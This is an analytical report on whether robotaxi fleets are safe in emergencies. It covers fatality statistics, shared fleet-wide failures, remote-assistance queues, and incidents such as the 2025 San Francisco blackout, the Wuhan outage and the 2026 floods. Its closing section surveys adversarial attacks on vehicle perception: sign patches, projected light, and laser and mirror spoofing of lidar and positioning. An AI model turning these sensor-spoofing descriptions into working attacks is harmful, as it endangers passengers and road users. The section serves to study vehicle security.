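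Two journalists disagree about the same record. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that driverless cars make mistakes people wouldn't make, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that he should have compared how often each kind of mistake happens. That reply is right for surprises that affect one car at a time, in conditions where the fleet regularly drives. It is less convincing when one surprise affects every car at once or when the fleet has hardly driven in the relevant conditions.

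### Shared failures

When a traffic light goes dark, some human drivers stop, some creep forward and a few drive straight through. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman says that cars in a fleet with the same software don't respond independently, so an event their developers didn't prepare for can cause the same failure in every car. Shared failures like this, which engineers call common cause failures, therefore need separate treatment.

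Two fleets can have the same average number of failures but very different worst cases. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each have a 2% chance of failing in a blackout. If they fail independently, about 20 will fail and almost never more than 40. If the blackout triggers a fault in either all of them or none, there is a 98% chance that none will fail and a 2% chance that all 1,000 will. The expected number of failures is 20 in both cases. Even 20 failed cars could block junctions and delay an ambulance, but a city can tow that many away in an evening, whereas it may have no way to remove 1,000.

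Real fleets fall between these extremes. Cars running identical software can behave differently because they are on different streets and receive different sensor readings. But they also share maps, mobile networks and operations centres, so a whole fleet can fail at once even when its driving software works. Robotaxis in Wuhan stopped during an outage in their own service.

Remote assistance is especially vulnerable when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars in one city ask for help together, each answer takes 30 seconds, and all of the roughly 70 assistants Waymo has on duty work on that city. They can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits about seven minutes. If every car then has a new question every five minutes, 200 requests arrive each minute and the queue keeps growing, even if none of the questions is difficult.

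Smith adds that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Robotaxis sometimes block other robotaxis, so staff may need to free one car before they can move the next. A system that treats each car as a separate case could miss this. He also thinks the industry's standard should set minimum requirements for a safe stop. He argues that a car that just pauses in a live lane while it waits for advice, in a way no human driver would, fits Level 3 better than Level 4.

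Shared software also has an advantage, since an effective repair can reach the whole fleet quickly. That repair helps in the next emergency, but in the first one the cars must rely on whatever their developers have already prepared.

### How many miles show that deaths are rare

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet may not have driven far enough to measure their rate. Suppose each mile carries a chance p of a fatal crash. The chance of driving n miles without one is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible value of p to be the one that gives a fleet only a 5% chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is roughly 3/n. The general result, called the "rule of three", is that after no events in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an event in each trial is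 about 3/n.

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars' safety by test-driving before release.

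They didn't mean that cities should wait for proof. Kalra also worked on the research behind RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. The two positions are compatible, because a policy can save lives on average before anyone can show that it will.

The human death rate has changed little since then. NHTSA puts it at 1.19 per 100 million miles for 2024. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates 1.10 for 2025, and Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a national figure of 1.02 for January to June 2026. At these rates, the death-free distances needed are 252 million, 272 million and 294 million miles. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be very nearly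 enough at the 2025 rate.

Waymo had roughly three crashes with serious injury or death through June 2026, counted regardless of fault, so at most about three were fatal. The true number could be higher if Waymo has yet to obtain some police reports, or if someone died in a crash that didn't touch its car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a man's death in Dallas in August, after the period the mileage covers. Another car struck him first.

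The table shows what each possible number of fatal crashes would mean, assuming one death in each. The last column assumes no further deaths.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Deaths per 100 million miles | 95% upper limit | Total miles needed to bring the limit down to 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 | 431 million |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 572 million |
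| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 | 705 million |

With even one death, the mileage can't show at 95% confidence that Waymo's cars are involved in either fewer or more deaths than the national average. One death would put their observed rate at about a third of the average, and three would match the average. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. At Waymo's recent pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, driving that far would take more than 40 years.

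These calculations are strict on Waymo in some ways. The national rate spreads a death in a two-car crash over the miles of both cars, while the table counts the whole death against Waymo's miles. The 95% confidence standard is a convention, and Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components. At that level, 63 million death-free miles would be enough. But the national rate is also too easy to beat because it includes motorcycles, whose riders died at about 20 times the overall rate when Kalra and Paddock wrote.

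Waymo can also argue that if serious injuries are down by 95%, deaths are probably down too. This is persuasive for ordinary collisions, where deaths and serious injuries have much the same causes. It is much less persuasive for a car that enters deep water, because there may be no series of minor injuries before someone drowns.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about situations in which people failed, but because the study used only human crashes, it can't show where the software would fail and a person would cope.

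All the mileage figures combine many versions of the software. Koopman points out that each update, new vehicle or new city can make the old data a weaker guide to the future. If only the roughly 50 million miles from the latest quarter counted, and nobody had died in them, the upper limit would be about 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. Discarding all the older data would be too strict, since most of what a system does well should survive an update. But an update can introduce a new fault across the fleet, and the miles driven before the update don't directly test for it.

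### Counting emergencies instead of miles

Miles are an even poorer measure of how well a fleet handles emergencies that affect all its cars at once. If 1,000 robotaxis drive at 10 miles per hour through a six-hour blackout, they add 60,000 miles to the record. But because those miles all come from one blackout, and the cars may all be running the same software, they are close to a single test of whether the fleet will fail together.

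Suppose a fleet has come through five independent emergencies without a catastrophe. The highest plausible chance of one in the next emergency is the value of p for which (1 − p)^5 = 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. The rule of three would give 60%, because it is accurate only for large numbers of trials. Bringing this upper limit below 10% would take 29 emergencies without a catastrophe, and bringing it below 1% would take 299, but no city will have that many earthquakes in the lifetime of a software version.

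The five emergencies can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45%, but that figure isn't a forecast. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, puts the chance of failure in the next emergency at 1 in 7, or about 14%. Good engineering evidence could justify a much lower estimate, but the confidence would then come from that evidence, and people expected to rely on it could reasonably ask to see it.

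A single emergency contains some information about individual cars. Statisticians who study grouped data would treat 1,000 cars as equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 999r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between their outcomes. All 1,000 count if r is zero, but they count as only about ten if r is 0.1. Many successful crossings of dark junctions can therefore show that the software usually handles a dark signal correctly, while leaving much more doubt about whether the network or the assistance queue will work in the next emergency.

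Even five emergencies are unlikely to be similar enough to count as repeated trials. A blackout leaves the road intact, whereas an earthquake may crack it, drop debris on it and cut the power as well. The calculation also assumes that nobody chooses when an emergency happens, so it doesn't apply to attackers who wait until the system is vulnerable.

### Conditions that stay out of the record

Testing a car with more ordinary driving is a slow way to learn about dangerous situations. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. Most combinations of speed and distance are safe, so nearly all random tests may be of safe cases, with too few failures to estimate how often they occur.

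Operators also make some dangerous conditions rarer in the data by withdrawing their cars. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service on the evening of the blackout and resumed it the next day. Pausing was sensible, but it added no evidence about how the cars would have driven in those hours. If a company stops for every severe storm, its cars drive zero miles in severe storms and the rule of three can't set a useful limit. The company will tend to keep operating in milder storms, and its results there may be a misleading guide to severe ones.

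Pausing in storms can also bias the comparison with people, who often keep driving. Suppose people drive 2% of their miles in storms and crash there at five times their fair-weather rate. Their average crash rate will be 8% higher than if they had stayed home in storms. If a robotaxi fleet sat out every storm and reported an 82% reduction, its reduction compared with people driving in fair weather would be about 81%, so the bias is tiny. The more serious problem is that the 82% figure doesn't show how the fleet would drive in a storm.

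Some conditions are missing because of where the fleet operates. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so neither its miles nor its human benchmark covers snowstorms. Waymo's counting rules leave out other events. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that entered US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 because of a routing error. It wasn't qualified to drive on freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane on a stretch with no shoulder. A little over two minutes later, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain.

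Waymo reported the crash to regulators, but the company's comparison excludes it, both because it happened on a freeway and because, on this account, nothing touched the Waymo. Koopman and Smith worry about this kind of failure, in which a car makes a fallback stop and other people bear the risk. This kind of failure appears to be uncommon. Understanding AI reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

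People who trust the everyday record have a good reply to much of this, which is that robotaxis can avoid crashing in a flood by not driving in one. An operator can order its entire fleet off the road, which no city can do with its human drivers. People may also risk driving in bad conditions to get to work, and a robotaxi doesn't have that reason to take the risk. If a fleet really did drive only in fair weather, its fair-weather record would be most of the evidence anyone needed to judge its safety.

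The reply doesn't cover cars already on the road when conditions change. An earthquake gives almost no warning, and a cloudburst can flood an underpass while a robotaxi is driving towards it. An order to withdraw has to reach the cars over a network that may have failed. Each car then needs a passable route to a place where it can stop, away from junctions, fire station driveways and low ground. Its passengers may still be far from their destination, in the conditions that made driving unsafe.

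Withdrawing the service also does more harm as people come to depend on it. Smith cites a federal advisory committee that recommended studying how a loss of driving skills could affect evacuations. If many households had given up their cars, withdrawing the fleet before a hurricane would avoid crashes but leave those households without transport.

For cars on the road when an emergency begins, the relevant period runs from the start of the hazard until the last car is somewhere safe. An operator could record how many cars were on the road at the start, how long they took to get off it, and how many stopped where they endangered or obstructed someone. Waymo's public safety data include its crashes and mileage, but none of these figures.

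## What driverless fleets did in blackouts, floods and emergencies

The closest thing to a record of what a driverless fleet did in an emergency comes from San Francisco, where state and city officials pressed Waymo to account for how its cars behaved in the blackout of 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation of the local power company, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), cut electricity to nearly a third of the city. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

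### Dark signals and a queue for help

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can cross. The company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the following week, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

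Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals around noon and reports that its cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when their requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume. Cars wait for an answer after asking for confirmation, so some stood at junctions and added to the congestion. At a March 2026 city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that the scale of the outage and the system's caution at dark junctions together slowed the answers as the outage lasted into the evening.

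The sun also set shortly before 5 p.m. that day. Unlit signals are harder to see in the dark, so nightfall may have led the cars to send requests more often. This is a guess from the timing, and Waymo's explanations don't mention nightfall.

A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cars send 10 requests a minute and the assistants answer 8. The queue grows by 2 a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait 120 / 8 = 15 minutes. A car that joins t minutes into the overload waits t/4 minutes, so waits pass two minutes once the overload has lasted eight minutes. Even if the company stops taking new passengers after that hour and requests drop to 4 a minute, the assistants still need another half hour to clear the backlog.

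Something similar seems to have happened in San Francisco. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but the city received most of its reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 p.m., according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency filed the comments with the same commission on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

An operations centre can look well staffed until shortly before it fails. In the simplest queueing model, with requests arriving at random and one server, the average wait is ρ / (μ − λ). Here λ is the number of requests a minute, μ is the number the server can answer a minute, and ρ is λ/μ. If the server can answer eight requests a minute, the average wait is 7.5 seconds when four arrive each minute and nearly two and a half minutes when 7.6 arrive, although the server can still keep up. Dozens of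 assistants sharing one queue would have shorter waits at the same load, but their waits would also climb steeply as demand approached capacity.

These sums do not account for traffic, including robotaxis that block one another. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to reach him.

### How many cars stalled

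Axios noted in the first days that Waymo hadn't explained why its cars were stopped for so long. The company also withheld the number of stops. According to The Voice of San Francisco, it called the figure a trade secret at a hearing in January 2026, and the judge reprimanded it. Waymo then disclosed 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help.

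Several later accounts misread that number as a count of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to over 1,500 stalled ones. Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, so the average car made about 1.9 such stops.

Waymo says the total of 1,593 long stops includes cars that were stuck in congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, not only cars stopped at dark signals. If all of the stops had been at dark signals, there would have been at most 23 for every 100 crossings. The true rate is lower, but only Waymo could calculate it.

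Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks collected 62 cars and that first responders moved two. The total of 64 matches SFMTA's calculation from Waymo's percentages, though some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic. San Francisco, however, counts at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

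How long the cars blocked the road matters more than how often they stopped, because a two-minute stop at a quiet corner and a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance each count as one stop. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined at the March hearing to say how long the cars had blocked the road.

SFMTA's records show 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved more than one car. In seven incidents, stalled Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes these figures are too low, because staff were busy with the emergency and the count excluded complaints without a location. But some of the sevenfold rise must come from the blackout itself, since a robotaxi in a citywide traffic jam may be in someone's way even if it is driving correctly. The agency concedes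 that it can't cleanly separate the cars' failures from the effects of the blackout.

### Fire crews on hold

San Francisco's fire department recorded three cases in which a Waymo hindered its work. At 2:20 p.m. the first crew to reach the burning substation had to move one that was blocking traffic so the units behind them could get through. At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out for a call near Natoma and 7th Streets, encountered a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Soon after 5:30 p.m. another Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue while an extra unit was trying to reach a building fire. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo's chief executive about the Grant Avenue car by 5:46 p.m.

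The substation case came more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the queue doesn't explain it. That car seems to have had the usual trouble robotaxis have at emergency scenes. The ambulance case is the most serious recorded harm from the blackout, although the city doesn't report what happened to the patient.

Dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That day, 911 calls were about 40% above average, though the large majority of them had nothing to do with driverless cars.

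In its filing, Waymo calls the blackout "a novel challenge". The power failure may have been new to the fleet, but Waymo had six months' notice that its hotline could fail in an emergency. SFMTA describes an emergency on 8 June 2025 in which dispatchers called five times, spent 38 minutes on the phone and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives a competing account of why the cars stopped, reporting that 5G mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the broadcaster that the cars could have pulled over without a signal, and he blamed regulators for requiring a connection. But if the whole fleet had lost contact, requests could not have piled up at the operations centre. Patchy coverage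 could still have slowed some exchanges. Bryant Walker Smith, writing before Waymo published its explanation, also raised the possibility that cars had rejected the advice they were given. Too many requests for too few staff is the best-supported cause, though the evidence comes almost entirely from Waymo.

At the March hearing Sam Cooper, who runs Waymo's incident response programme, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". He said the company hadn't cancelled trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Waymo had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when the power would return, which proved too optimistic.

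Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. In the invented queue, cutting requests from 10 a minute to 7 would prevent a lasting backlog without adding assistants. This would not help cars that send requests for other reasons, such as debris on the road. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, the former road safety adviser, calls for federal rules that would ensure backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for its rulemaking to address.

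Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymos idling in the city's holiday gridlock the following July ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Electric cars caught in the same jam can run out of charge at about the same time, and each stranded car makes the jam worse for the others.

### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan without any blackout or storm. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars were affected.

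The share of the fleet that stopped depends on which total is right. 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), from a Hong Kong news site, gives about 400 cars in Wuhan, which would mean a quarter stopped. A summary on Caixin Global's page gives more than 1,000, which would mean a tenth stopped. On either figure, many cars seem to have kept going, so the failure didn't affect the whole fleet.

The cars stopped in poor places when they failed. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some that halted in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) quotes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, who said his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He couldn't reach customer service, and about half an hour passed before an automated voice told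 him the cause was a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and his 20-minute trip took almost two hours.

Another passenger had an easier time, according to an account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The car stopped after turning a corner, and its screen showed a five-minute wait for staff. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, offered a refund and said it was all right to get out.

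Police reported no injuries, but several vehicles rear-ended stopped robotaxis. The doors opened, but some passengers stayed inside, probably sensibly, because traffic was passing close by, and called the police for help. The stop would have been harmless at a kerb, but here passengers were in danger whether they stayed in the car or got out.

Officials initially blamed a "system failure", which could describe almost anything. Two more specific explanations followed:

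- A lost connection. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost communication with Baidu's central systems, and that the driving software itself was a less likely culprit. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, presents the same explanation as fact and adds that the loss triggered an automatic stop. It doesn't name a source.
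- A command from Baidu. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports that a preliminary inquiry found that Baidu's engineers had ordered moving cars to stop, without authorisation, so that they could collect data.

The second explanation is more specific and supposedly comes from investigators, but NOWnews reported it second-hand. The first fits what passengers heard that night, but this is weak support because customer service agents may have said "network" before anyone knew the cause. Baidu's logs could show which explanation is right, because they would contain a command if the cars were ordered to stop and a gap in messages if they lost their connection. FintecDaily reported in September 2026 that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

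The two explanations for why a hundred cars stopped in traffic that Tuesday evening would call for different repairs. If the connection failed, Baidu needs cars that can reach the side of the road without it. If an engineer's order stopped them, it needs limits on who can send such an order to moving cars, and probably a check in the car that prevents it from halting in a fast lane. Neither explanation involves perception or anything unusual on the road.

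Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day and resumed part of it in outlying districts in August. China also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 星岛头条.

### The floods of 2026

In April 2026 an empty Waymo detected water on a flooded road in San Antonio, slowed down but kept going, and the water swept it away. The incident led to the May recall, and Waymo issued a software update. It was luck that nobody was in the car, because the same software was carrying passengers on other trips.

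The car had detected the water but still had to judge its depth. Depth is the height of the water's surface minus the height of the road beneath it, and brown water hides the road. Suppose a lidar two metres above the ground points at water 20 metres ahead. Its beam meets the surface at an angle of less than 6 degrees, and by the standard equations for reflection, about half of the light reflects away from the car. The rest enters the water, which absorbs near-infrared light quickly, and mud scatters much of what is left. Any light that reaches the road faces the same losses on the way back. Radar waves mostly bounce off the surface. A camera can record a half-covered wheel or kerb, but on an empty road there may be nothing of known height to compare with the waterline.

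A driving system could in principle estimate the depth of floodwater indirectly, by comparing the height of the water's edge with the height of the dry road, which its stored map may include. If the road falls by 5 centimetres in every metre, the water 12 metres beyond its edge is about 60 centimetres deep. The calculation fails if the map's heights are inaccurate, if waves or glare hide the edge, or if the flood has washed part of the road away. It also doesn't measure the current, which can move a car in water that would be passable if still.

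The car also has to judge the depth early. At 40 mph, braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 32 metres to stop, even if it starts braking at once. On the same slope, the water 32 metres past its edge would be 1.6 metres deep. A system that can't measure depth therefore has to treat water as dangerous from a distance, including many puddles that any car could cross. People can't see through brown water either, but how they respond to it is a separate question.

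After the update, Waymos still drove onto flooded roads during storms in the third week of May. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of one in Atlanta that had stopped in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo suspended service in six cities. It also temporarily took its cars off highways because of construction zones.

It isn't clear which part of the system failed in Atlanta. The car may not have recognised the water, may have underestimated its depth, or may have made the same decision as the car in San Antonio. If it recognised the water and drove on, the update failed at its main purpose, but a rule about how to respond to floods wouldn't have helped if the car never recognised the water.

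On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes videos of one Waymo stopped in a flooded crosswalk while other cars drove around it, and of another that idled in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. Waymo paused service around 11 a.m. and told customers it would resume once roads improved and the forecast was clear. Engadget had no explanation from Waymo for the stalls.

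These stalls look like a different failure from those in San Antonio and Atlanta. In spring the cars drove into water they should have avoided, whereas in November at least some of them blocked the road because they were, in Engadget's words, "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through it. If the software stopped cars that could have continued, it may have been working as the recall intended, with more blocked lanes as an expected result. That is probably an improvement, since blocking a junction is less serious than putting a passenger at risk of drowning. But the car in the crosswalk was already in water when it stopped, so it hadn't avoided the flood either.

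Waymo's delay in suspending service was part of the problem in both San Francisco emergencies. When the cars can't judge a hazard well, withdrawing them is the main protection left. In the blackout, Waymo suspended service about six hours after detecting the first dark traffic signals, and in November it paused service only after cars had got stuck.

### The Austin shooting and the Dallas explosion

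At an emergency scene, a driverless car's sensors can easily detect flashing lights, but the car has more difficulty working out where the crews need to go and getting out of their way.

When San Francisco firefighters need a robotaxi to move, they first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company's staff through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the staff can't move the car remotely, they can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. SFMTA objects that each step takes someone away from the emergency. During the Grant Avenue fire, the city sent robotaxi operators two messages asking them to keep their cars out of the area, but a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the first message.

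At around 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and wounded 13 others in an entertainment district in central Austin. Fox News reported that investigators were looking into a possible terrorist link. A Waymo going to pick up a passenger reached a blocked road and began a U-turn. According to Waymo, an ambulance appeared during the turn and the car "briefly yielded". Footage shows the car sideways across the street, starting and stopping as bystanders shouted at it to move. A police officer got in and drove it into a garage.

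According to Waymo, the car perceived both the roadblock and the ambulance and followed a reasonable rule for each. It began turning around at the closure, then stopped to give way to the ambulance. The car's mistake was deciding to stop halfway through the turn, which left it across the ambulance's path, when completing the turn might have cleared the way.

Robert Luckritz, who heads the local ambulance service, said in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* that his crews arrived within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the car had "any impact on patient outcomes". He is well placed to judge and had no obvious reason to protect Waymo. But his service sent more than 20 crews and other resources, and 57 seconds was how long the first of them took to arrive. The same obstruction could do much more harm if only one ambulance were coming. John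 Nohinek, a lawyer who tracks incidents involving driverless cars, told CBS News that Austin had been "very lucky". He also described a Waymo in Atlanta that carried its passenger past emergency vehicles and into an active crime scene.

Less is public about the Dallas case. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes police body camera video recorded after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. An empty Waymo was blocking emergency crews, and a deputy constable had to drive it out of the way. The video shows the obstruction but not why the car was there or whether the delay harmed anyone.

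The Austin and Dallas incidents each involved a single car, so more remote assistants might not have prevented either. In both, an officer solved the problem by getting in and driving the car, which works as long as someone is free to do it.

### Earthquakes, wildfires and hurricanes

None of these events was an earthquake, a wildfire or a hurricane. Philip Koopman and San Francisco's officials base their warnings about earthquakes on inferences from the blackout, and don't cite a case in which a driverless fleet was on the road during an earthquake. Their premises are sound, though. SFMTA points to the city's history of fires after earthquakes, going back to 1906, and expects that in another earthquake, broken gas pipes would start fires and road damage would change the routes that fire engines and evacuees can use.

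Each event so far has involved only part of that scenario. In San Francisco, the traffic lights were out, but most of the cars could evidently still contact the operations centre. In Wuhan, the cars may have lost their connection, but the traffic lights and roads were working. A strong earthquake could cause both problems at once, and a car that stopped to ask for help would then get no answer. Waymo's new method of marking a blackout region could still reduce the need for help if the message reaches the cars before the network fails.

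Operators usually have days to withdraw their cars before a hurricane. Forecasters can also predict heavy rain, but on 18 November Waymo's cars were still carrying passengers when the streets flooded.

### How many of these were failures of perception

There are eight events to classify, including the July battery failures. The classifications below are judgements based on public accounts, and no cause has been published for three of the events.

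| Event | What failed | Was it perception? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Remote assistance | Not mainly |
| Austin shooting, March 2026 | Decision about where to stop | No |
| Wuhan outage, March 2026 | Network, or an order from the operator | No |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Decision to go on into water of unknown depth | Partly |
| Atlanta flood, May 2026 | Unknown | Possibly |
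| Dallas gas explosion, reported June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| San Francisco gridlock, July 2026 | Battery charge | No |
| San Francisco flood, November 2026 | Unknown | Possibly |

Perception was not the main failure in four of the eight incidents. It was or may have been part of the cause in three others, all floods, and the Dallas incident can't be classified. The blackout is the least certain of the four, because Waymo claims only that its cars recognise dark signals confidently "in most contexts", so some of the requests may have come from cars that weren't sure what they were seeing. Even so, better cameras or lidar would probably have done little to help the ambulance that waited 40 minutes in San Francisco, and nothing to help the passengers on Wuhan's ring road.

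## Whether attacks on perception work on vehicles in service

The first prominent reports that small, carefully chosen changes to pictures could mislead image classifiers date from 2013, according to *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Driverless cars use the same kind of network to recognise their surroundings. Researchers have since deceived cameras, lidar, radar and satellite positioning. These deceptions endanger a robotaxi's passengers only if they work on a moving car with several sensors and make the car do something harmful, and far fewer experiments have tested that.

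### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Let x be a camera image, y its correct label and f the network. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

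Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is its limit, usually low enough that a person would hardly notice the difference. The attacker keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image to increase L, which training reduces by adjusting the network on fixed images.

A toy classifier shows how a tiny change to an image can change the answer. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. Raising or lowering each pixel at random by 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, typically moves the total by about 0.01. Choosing the more harmful direction for each pixel moves it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times as far. Both altered images would look about equally noisy to a person.

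Real networks are more complicated, and Ji and colleagues note that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. But the sum shows how a camera system could cope with years of dirt and rain and still fail on a pattern that someone has computed, since ordinary driving involves plenty of random noise but almost none of the worst-case kind.

An attacker needs access to the network to compute the worst change exactly, and researchers call an attack made with that access a white-box attack. Robotaxi companies keep their networks private, so an outsider would normally have to make a black-box attack, without that access. Adversarial examples sometimes transfer from one network to another, so the outsider could design the change on a publicly available model and hope that it also fools the car's.

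### Signs, light, lidar points, objects and words

Attacks on traffic signs usually use patches or posters. The attacker changes a small area as much as necessary, instead of changing the whole image slightly. A hiding attack stops the car from detecting a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that isn't there. Ji and colleagues confined their patches to the edges of signs, where drivers are less likely to notice them, and fooled recognition models up to 90% of the time. They also photographed printed versions from various distances and angles, but they didn't test a car.

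Projectors and lasers can alter a sign's appearance without anyone touching it, and the change disappears when the light goes off. Cameras may also register infrared light that people can't see. These attacks need special equipment and the right lighting, and filters in car cameras block much of the infrared.

Lidar can be deceived because it measures distance by timing echoes. A laser pulse from elsewhere that arrives at the right moment can register as an echo from an object that doesn't exist. Stronger false signals can also overwrite the real ones, so a real object vanishes from the point cloud. An attacker can also use mirrors instead of a laser. If a pulse travels 8 metres to a mirror, another 5 metres to a wall, and returns the same way, the lidar records a point 13 metres away in the direction of the mirror. A mirror tilted differently can send pulses away from a real obstacle, so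 the road appears empty.

Other attacks use objects with misleading shapes or positions. Researchers have designed 3D-printed shapes that lidar or camera detectors miss. A 2025 survey of sensor attacks by Zhang and colleagues describes another experiment, in which objects placed around a parked car led prediction software to expect the car to move. That error could make a driving system brake hard to give way to the parked car.

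An attacker can also target a car's estimate of its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world use of lidar spoofing to distort a robot's position estimate over a long journey, though the robot was not a car. False satellite signals can also shift the estimate, but driving systems limit the effect by combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and lidar.

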